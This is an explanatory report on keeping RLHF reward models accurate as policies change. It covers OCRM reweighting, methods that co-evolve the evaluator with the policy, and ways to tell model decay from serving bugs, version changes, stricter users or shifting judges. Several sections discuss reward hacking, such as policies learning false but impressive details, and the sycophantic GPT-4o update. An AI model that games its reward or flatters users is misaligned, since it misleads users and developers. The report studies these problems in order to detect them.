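*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (OCRM for short) proposes a way to update the reward model without any new labels. It gives more weight to old pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. For a pair of answers y₁ and y₂ to prompt x, the weight is

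w = [π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x)] / [π₀(y₁|x) · π₀(y₂|x)]

If the policy is now twice as likely as the reference model to write each answer in a pair, that pair counts four times as much when training the reward model. With unlimited labels, this weighting gives the reward model that best fits the current policy's answers. The developer then tunes the policy further, measuring the KL penalty from its latest version.

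On Reddit summaries, ordinary RLHF gave a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model a win rate of 62.9% against the dataset's own summaries, averaged over three seeds. Three rounds of OCRM raised it to 73.6%. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 80.5% to 89.6% on summaries, but only from 66.1% to 69.5% on chatbot prompts. The same reward model judged these comparisons and supplied the training labels. In a longer run, the win rate rose from 71.7% after three rounds to 74.4% after four and 74.9% after five, so the gains shrank here too.

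Much of the improvement seems to come from measuring the KL penalty from the latest policy. In a test with one seed, ordinary RLHF reached a win rate of 59.6%. Making this change with the original reward model raised it to 67.5%, and three rounds of the full method reached 71.7%. The remaining 4.2 points are hard to separate from chance, because win rates for ordinary RLHF had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across seeds.

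The weights were also nearly equal, because the researchers raised them to the power of 0.001 to keep them from becoming enormous for long answers. If two 100-token answers have both become 10% more likely at every token, the raw weight is about 190 million, but the flattened weight is at most about 1.02. Powers up to 30 times as large made no consistent difference to the results. The published comparisons don't include a useful control, which would be to retrain the reward model with exactly equal weights and move the penalty in the same way.

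Reweighting can't add information that the labels lack. If all the labeled answers are 100 to 200 words long, no set of weights will reveal that 700 words is too long. Large weights also make the result depend on a few pairs. The paper's bound on the reward model's error grows in proportion to the largest weight W, so keeping the bound constant takes about W² times as many labels.

The method suits a developer who has a single batch of labels and can't afford another. It requires the probability of the original model writing each answer, which makes it hard to use on data pooled from several models. But it added only about 19% to training time in the Pythia experiment.

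### Updating the evaluator along with the policy

Several 2026 methods update the evaluator repeatedly during training, usually by having a language model rewrite the rubrics. One reason is that a policy's answers become more alike as it improves. GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, compares each answer's score with the average for the same prompt, so if every answer gets the same score, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

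*EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write both the answers and the rubrics. Training switched between the two tasks every 50 steps, and a small frozen judge applied the rubrics. The resulting policy averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks. Training the rubric writer first, then freezing it, gave at most 68.3%, and rubrics written by GPT-4.1 gave 66.7%. A conventional reward model did worst, at 59.7%, even though it was by far the best at picking the preferred answer on standard tests.

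Most of the lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics comes from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, which accounts for 27.5 of the 30.7 points separating the two totals. Without it, the averages would be 67.7% and 67.4%.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes an evaluator that reads the policy's current answers to a prompt, then writes criteria to distinguish them. Training on this feedback raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 38.5% to 67.1%, compared with 58.5% for the same model trained on fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model. In a second round, the updated evaluator improved the policy more than the previous one did, which is more direct evidence that updating the evaluator helps.

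In *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model revises the whole reward system, including how it scores answers and combines the scores. Every five training steps, the language model looks for failures in recent answers and proposes changes. The system tests each change on those answers and keeps the current rewards if no change improves on them. The table compares the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

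| Training | Writing score | Roleplay score | Reward hacking in writing | Reward hacking in roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 54.9 | 60.9 | 7.7% | 6.1% |
| Fixed rubric | 56.3 | 59.9 | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 65.7 | 6.5% | 5.3% |

The researchers also used EvoRS's final reward system, unchanged, from the start of a new run. The resulting model scored 56.3 on writing, about the same as with a fixed rubric, and 60.6 on roleplay, slightly below the starting model. So a good final reward system wasn't enough. Perhaps its later corrections targeted flaws that the early policy didn't have yet, and gave that policy little to learn from.

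Updating the evaluator regularly doesn't guarantee that it keeps up with the policy. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, repeated EvoLM's fixed schedule for longer. The share of prompts on which every answer got the same reward stayed between 27% and 32% until step 800, then rose to 44% at step 1,000. They measured this on only 100 prompts, so chance could explain some of the jump. But average performance on five benchmarks also rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000.

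The RACE method updates the rubrics when the rewards stop distinguishing between answers, instead of on a fixed schedule. Its developers report that it beat the best fixed schedule on all eight of their test tasks.

### Can the evaluator and policy settle on the same mistake?

The main objection to these methods is that a policy and its evaluator may come to share errors instead of correcting them. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey of reward hacking that this happens often. The danger is greatest when the evaluator's labels come from the policy's own progress.

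EvoLM shows how this could happen. It makes some preference pairs by treating the policy's current answer as better than one from an earlier step. That is reasonable while the policy is improving. But if the policy has started adding false but impressive details, the newer answer is worse, and the rubric writer is rewarded for rubrics that favor it. Those rubrics then push the next policy even harder toward adding such details.

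RACE carries a similar risk. It takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers under the old rubric and trains the new rubric to separate them in the same order. If the old order was wrong, training reinforces the mistake. If all the answers tied, a fixed rule picks the order, so it contains no information about quality.

DynamicRubric rewards an evaluator for separating answers and also tests each rubric on anchors, which are answers to the same prompt that already have an outside ranking. The anchors are needed because reversing every yes and no would separate the answers equally well but favor the worst ones. Removing the anchors lowered the evaluator's average accuracy from 58.1% to 56.9%, while removing the reward for separating answers lowered it to 52.7%. The anchors helped less than the argument for them suggests, at least over one training run. They are also only as good as their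 ranking, and a fixed set can't reflect new tastes.

Li, Xin and colleagues can point to benchmarks with answer keys, since a shared preference for impressive answers won't make a wrong calculation correct. This is a good reply for mathematics and code, but less so for tone or honesty. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended test of the 12, EvoLM scored 42.2%, below the 45.9% from rubrics that the same model wrote without training.

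They also compared EvoLM's rubrics with rubrics written by human experts. On health questions, the two sets of rubrics ranked pairs of answers the same way 58.4% of the time, up from 53.0% before training. On research questions, agreement rose from 57.2% to 59.3%. Training moved the rubrics toward the experts' judgments, but guessing would give 50% agreement.

The evidence from EvoRS is stronger on reward hacking. Three outside models judged the final answers, and the audits looked for kinds of reward hacking that the researchers had defined beforehand and hidden from the designer. If the policy and its evaluator had merely adapted to each other, the answers would probably fail at least one of these checks. But the outside judges are also language models and could share some of the evaluator's preferences.

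A model trained with DynamicRubric now answers all the AI queries in WeChat Search, which receives tens of millions of requests a day. In a live test, it significantly increased search volume, time spent and positive user reactions compared with the previous model. The developers haven't published the size of these increases. More searches could also mean that people had to ask again, and favorable reactions can accompany worse answers, as they did with GPT-4o's update. Because the baseline was an older production model, the test can't show how much of the improvement came from updating the evaluator.

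Human labels don't fully protect against this either. If all the annotators like flattery, their fresh labels would confirm the mistake in every round. Fresh labels help most when the annotators differ from the original ones or can check whether an answer is true.

### Noise, hacking or shift?

The table sets out what each method can repair and the risk that comes with it.

| Method | What it can repair | What it can make worse |
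|---|---|---|
| Pooling labels from every round | Random label noise, and reward errors on the tuned policy's answers | Preference drift, because outdated labels keep their full weight |
| Discounting old labels | Preference drift | Random noise, because fewer labels count |
| Restarting from the original model | Reward hacks learned in earlier rounds | Progress, because each round repeats the earlier tuning |
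| Reweighting old labels (OCRM) | Reward errors on answers close to the labeled ones | Noise, if a few pairs get most of the weight |
| Updating the evaluator during training | Rewards that the policy has learned to exploit or that no longer separate its answers | Errors that the policy and evaluator share |

When labels contain random noise, keeping only the latest ones can discard a lot of useful information. By the earlier rule of thumb, 4,000 pooled labels with 20% noise are worth about 1,440 clean ones, while the latest 1,000 are worth only 360. Noise-robust losses can be combined with any of these schedules, but they don't correct a bias that annotators share.

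A change in what users ask for is in principle the easiest shift to repair, because the developer can sample prompts from current traffic and collect labels for them. The controlled experiments above didn't test this, since they all used fixed sets of prompts.

In the earlier example, growth in new kinds of request lowered the model's overall win rate from 68.2% to 62.8%. If retraining raised its win rate on those requests from 52% to 65%, the overall rate would return to 68.0%. If retraining also lowered its win rate on familiar requests by two points, the overall rate would reach only 66.8%.

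## How can a team tell decay from other causes of worse answers?

A team can tell decay from other causes if it keeps copies of its launch-day models, prompts and answers, and then changes one thing at a time. User ratings alone aren't enough, because a routing error or rising user expectations can also lower them. The remedy depends on the cause, since retraining on fresh feedback won't fix a routing error.

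### What else makes answers look worse?

| Cause | What changes | How it usually shows |
|---|---|---|
| Serving bug | The software or hardware that runs the model | A sudden drop on some servers or platforms, sometimes with garbled text |
| New system prompt or settings | The instructions and defaults around the model | A drop in one product but not in the API |
| Silent version change | The weights behind an unchanged name | A jump on one date, often better on some tasks and worse on others |
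| Compression | The precision of the stored weights | Small changes on nearly every prompt |
| A customer's fine-tuning | The customer's own copy of the model | Complaints about that copy only |
| Rising expectations | The standard that users apply | Lower ratings for every model at once |
| A changed judge | The person or model that does the scoring | New scores for text that hasn't changed |

Bugs, new settings, new versions, compression and fine-tuning all change πₜ in the gain formula, because the policy in service depends on everything between the user and the weights. These changes do give users worse answers, but undoing them restores the gain. Rising expectations lower the ratings of both models, so they mostly cancel out of the gain, and a changed judge affects only the measurement.

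### Three bugs behind one wave of complaints

In August 2025, some Claude users began to complain about worse answers. Three bugs in its serving systems caused the problem, as Anthropic explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

One bug sent ordinary requests to servers set up for conversations of up to a million tokens. When it started on August 5, it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change to load balancing on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people were affected repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

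Another bug, from August 25, gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third came from a compiler error that sometimes excluded the most probable token. This failure depended on details such as how many requests a chip was handling at once, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. This difference was a strong clue to the cause of the worse answers, because a change in users' tastes was unlikely to depend on which company's cloud they used.

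Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The first complaints also looked like normal variation in feedback. The programmer Willison wrote in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that such complaints are often unfounded, but that this time a botched upgrade had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

### When only the product changes

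The next wave of complaints had nothing to do with the servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, blames three changes to the product around the model:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to cut long waits.
- On March 26, it shipped a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour. Claude became forgetful and repetitive.
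- On April 16, it added a system prompt line that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more, and text between tool calls to 25.

The API never changed, so a customer could have located the problem without access to Anthropic's systems by sending the same coding task through both the API and Claude Code.

The word limits had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed system prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. By April 20 it had reversed or fixed all three changes, but some users still didn't believe everything was repaired, according to Fortune (2026). Users may keep complaining after a problem is fixed, so the number of complaints is a poor measure of whether a fix worked.

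Sometimes an investigation finds no main cause. In October 2025, OpenAI spent a week investigating complaints about its coding agent, Codex, and *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex Team, 2025) reports only small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a sampling bug made the model switch languages in under 0.25% of sessions. Users were also connecting more outside tools, and more of their sessions grew long enough for Codex to replace the conversation with a summary, which lowers performance when it happens repeatedly. So part of the apparent decline came from changes in how people used the model, which is distribution shift.

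The investigation missed a change, though, that OpenAI had shipped on October 1, a month before it published its findings. In January 2026, *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the developer johnzfitch, traced a slowdown to that change, and a fix followed within a day. A team that looks for bugs and finds none still shouldn't conclude that the model's tuning has decayed.

### Silent changes and customers' own training

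Outsiders can cheaply detect many changes to a hosted model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the letter "x", asks for one token back, and records the probabilities the API reports for the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the method compares averages over several requests. In tests on small models, it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

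The researchers tracked 189 endpoints (a model as served by one provider) for over four months. They found, for example, about 2.2 changes a year per endpoint at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. The method works only where the API returns probabilities, as it did for 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway. It also can't distinguish new weights from a new type of chip, or show whether the answers got worse.

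Compression is one possible reason for such a change. Storing each weight with fewer bits saves money but slightly alters nearly every probability, and Chauvin and colleagues suspect that some providers do it quietly. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. A team that has both the original and compressed versions can measure the effect on answer quality by having judges compare the two versions' answers to the same prompts.

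Customers also train their own copies of a model. Chauvin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that training in one domain can change answers in others. For example, if a shop fine-tunes its copy on thousands of curt replies about deliveries, the copy may also be curt with someone panicking about a presentation. The developer's original hasn't changed, so running general prompts through both would show whether the shop's training is responsible.

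As such copies take a growing share of traffic, they can lower the average gain across all customers, which a developer could mistake for decay.

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Researchers began testing ChatGPT repeatedly soon after its launch. *ChatLog* (2023) put the same questions from 21 benchmarks to it at regular intervals and mostly found shifts of less than 5%. That summer, Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the share of 500 prime numbers GPT-4 labeled correctly had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June.

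The figures came from the first version of Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). The test contained only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers. They found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite", and concluded that both were equally bad at the task.

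Chen, Zaharia and Zou revised their study to include 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. The two tests gave different results for March because they used different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any with a factor below 30, while Chen, Zaharia and Zou chose theirs at random. About 95% of composites in the range used (1,000 to 20,000) have a factor below 30, and more than half are even. The March version probably recognized many composites with small factors and guessed "prime" for the rest.

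The March version showed some skill that the June version didn't, but the June version may still have had it. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The average answer was 638 characters long in March and four in June, because the June version skipped the steps and gave only the answer.

The coding test is a clearer case of a change in behavior that looked like lost ability. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which made it fail when run directly. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs passed, so the code itself had improved since March.

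The failure was real for a customer whose software runs the code automatically, but the customer could fix it by removing the marks, without retraining the model. A team that sees a sudden drop in scores should therefore clean up the output or reword the prompt and score again before concluding that the model has lost an ability.

### Are people getting harder to please?

Users can also become stricter while a model stays the same. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million blind votes cast on Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. They kept only votes on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie, or say that both were bad.

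People's standards for an acceptable answer rose even when the models stayed the same. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that were compared often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. People's choice between two answers hardly changed. When voters picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model won as often at the end of the period as at the start.

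The rise also appeared among returning voters, so newcomers can't explain all of it. But the data identifies voters by network address, which several people can share. It also contains no text, so the researchers couldn't check whether people were asking harder questions, though they did adjust for language, difficulty labels and other features of the prompts.

The stable choices are modest evidence that preferences did not drift over those eight months. Preferences could still have moved in opposite directions on different kinds of request and cancelled out in an average over many pairs.

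Rising standards can also change a win rate, depending on how a team counts ties. Suppose the tuned model wins 70% of decisive votes, nobody votes for a tie, and the team counts "both are bad" as half a win for each side. If "both are bad" votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3%, the win rate falls from 66.9% to 65.3%, even though the tuned model still wins 70% of decisive votes. The team can avoid this by reporting "both are bad" votes separately.

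### When the judge is a model

A model judge can change far more abruptly than people do. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), language models reviewed the same papers before and after a version change. The share they accepted fell by 52 percentage points between two Claude Opus versions and by 53 between two Gemini versions. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers.

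A new version of a judge model can be stricter or more lenient than the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions gave to identical research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by a third of a standard deviation, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by almost three quarters of one. A new version of Mistral Small gave a single score to 93% of the proposals, though it wrote a different justification for each.

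Subtracting the average shift doesn't correct such scores, because the ranking changes too. In the three open-weight families tested, between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed when the model version changed. Some of that turnover was ordinary noise between runs, and the version change accounted for 12 to 35 percentage points.

Pinning the model version helps but isn't always enough. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias caused by compression, used Gemini and Claude as judges. When the researchers rescored 150 answers a day later, Gemini's labels had shifted, although the researchers had changed nothing. Claude matched its earlier decisions 95.3% of the time. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a hosted model's behavior changed between June and August under the same version name. One measured bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so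 a single overall score could have hidden the change.

To check whether the judge has changed, a team can keep a set of old answers and have the current judge score them again. A different score on identical text can only come from the judge. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a version upgrade moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, and rescoring 20 essays detected four of five shifts.

Detecting smaller shifts takes more answers. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a monitoring system that mixed stored, human-labeled answers into the stream that a judge was scoring. One real version change moved scores by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 stored answers and one rescored at every fifth position, the system caught the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers. With 50 stored answers, rescored a quarter as often, it caught the change in 7% of runs.

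Checking more often with the usual statistical test also makes a false alarm more likely. The test has a 5% false alarm rate for one check, but 20 independent checks would raise at least one false alarm 64% of the time. When Li repeated such a test after every new score, it raised an alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed. Li instead used a test designed for continuous monitoring, which kept false alarms to 3%. A team that prefers the usual test should fix the dates and sample sizes of its checks in advance.

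### What thumbs-up rates and A/B tests can't settle

Thumbs-up rates depend on which users leave ratings. Suppose 90% of users are satisfied, and that 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating. Then 64% of the ratings are positive. If a redesign makes the buttons less prominent and satisfied users rate half as often, the figure drops to 47% even though users are just as satisfied as before.

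Immediate ratings can also favor a model that people later regret trusting. In a small experiment in *RLHS* (2025), participants used a chatbot to decide whether to buy a product, rated the chatbot, and rated it again after learning more about the outcome. The model trained by ordinary RLHF at first scored slightly higher than one trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account, but satisfaction with it fell significantly at the second rating.

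An A/B test controls for changes in users, because both versions get the same kinds of requests at the same time. It can show whether an update is worse than the version it replaces if it measures the right thing, which OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o did not. But each test compares the update only with the current version. If five updates in a row each lose one point, and the test can detect only losses of three or more, the product loses five points and no test detects it. Keeping a small share of traffic on the launch version would reveal the total loss.

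Even that comparison would miss a gain that shrinks because requests changed, since it doesn't include an untuned reference model. Few companies would want to give users an untuned model for months, so the team has to compare the tuned and untuned models outside the product.

### Changing one thing at a time

At launch, the team saves the weights of the tuned and reference models, the software and settings used to run them, a random sample of prompts, and both models' answers to them. It also saves the exact instructions given to the judges. Months later, it collects a new sample of prompts in the same way and runs the comparisons in the table (the win rates are invented).

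| Answers compared | Prompts | Judged | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved answers | Launch | At launch | 60% |
| The same saved answers | Launch | Now | 58% |
| New answers from the saved models | New | Now | 55% |
| The live product against the saved reference model | New | Now | 52% |

The win rate has fallen eight points in all, and each row changes one thing. The first two rows use identical text, so the two-point drop between them comes from the judges. The third row keeps the same models and judges but uses new requests, which lowers the win rate by another three points. The last three points come from differences between the live product and the saved model, such as a bug, a system prompt or an update.

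The judges' two points are the hardest to interpret. If the judges are a random sample of users at each date, a change in their choices is preference drift, and the gain really has shrunk. If the judge is a model, the change probably reflects the judge more than the users. A team that relies on a model judge should also have some current users compare the saved answers. Li's method has the same limit, since a judge can agree less with the old human labels because it has become worse or because it now matches what people want.

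The judges shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or when. Mixing old and new pairs in random order within each session keeps fatigue or a revised guideline from affecting only one batch. Questions about current events should be grouped separately, because an answer that was right at launch may be wrong now.

The team also needs to check the saved models, which it can do by generating new answers to the launch prompts and comparing them with the saved answers. If the win rate on the new answers differs clearly from 58%, the saved models are no longer running as they did at launch.

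### How many comparisons does it take?

The number depends mostly on how small a drop the team wants to catch. For two independent samples, the standard formula for the comparisons needed in each period is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates. A 5% significance level (a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed) gives z₁ = 1.96, and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size) gives z₂ = 0.84. For a fall from 60% to 57%,

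n = 7.85 × (0.2400 + 0.2451) / 0.03² ≈ 4,200

| Fall in win rate | Comparisons in each period |
|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | 385 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,530 |
| 60% to 57% | 4,230 |
| 60% to 58.5% | 16,800 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many comparisons. Careless judges also raise the number needed. If they flip 20% of their choices at random, a fall from 60% to 57% appears as a fall from 56% to 54.2%, which takes about 12,000 comparisons to detect. Several comparisons from one user provide less information than the same number from different users. The 4,200 comparisons are enough only for the overall win rate, so a team that wants the same precision for each of ten kinds of request needs 42,000.

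Rejudging saved answers requires fewer judgments, because only pairs whose verdicts change count toward the measured difference. Suppose 15% of verdicts flip against the tuned model and 12% flip in its favor, for a net loss of three percentage points. The required sample size is then about 7.85 × 0.27 / 0.03², or 2,350 pairs, each judged twice.

The same arithmetic shows why Anthropic's routing error was hard to detect. If the wrong server cut a model's win rate by 20 points (an invented figure), an error affecting 0.8% of requests would lower the average by 0.16 points. Detecting that drop in overall win rates would take about 1.5 million comparisons in each period. When the error peaked at 16% of requests, about 3,700 would have been enough. Splitting the results by server would have worked far better than collecting more comparisons.

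### Is the reward model still right?

To detect reward hacking, a team can compare the reward model's predictions with fresh human choices. Suppose the reward model scores an updated model's answers 1.1 points above the old model's. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people should prefer the new answers 75% of the time. If blind human judges prefer them only 55% of the time, the update has raised the score much more than the quality.

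Part of that gap could be label noise, since judges who flip 20% of their choices would lower a true agreement rate of 75% to 65%. To control for this, the team can run the same check on pairs of answers from the reference model to the same prompts. If people agree with the reward model about as often as it predicts on those pairs, but not on the updated model's answers, tuning has probably exploited the reward model's errors.

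A team should run this check after every update. If the gap grows while the weights stay the same, the requests or the judges have changed. The check doesn't work when the judges share the reward model's bias, so some of the fresh labels should come from people who verify the facts in an answer or act on its advice before rating it.

### Has anyone run the full test?

No public study seems to have tracked one frozen RLHF model against its own reference model for months. The Chatbot Arena analysis comes closest, because its models were fixed and its voters didn't know which models they were judging, but it compared different companies' models rather than a tuned model with its untuned starting point. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared successive versions of a product, and the WildChat study compared models trained on older and newer prompts.

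Cost is probably not the main obstacle. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human preference, 4,200 comparisons would cost at least $4,200. Outsiders could run the test on any open-weight model whose developer also published the version from before preference tuning, though they would need a steady supply of real prompts.
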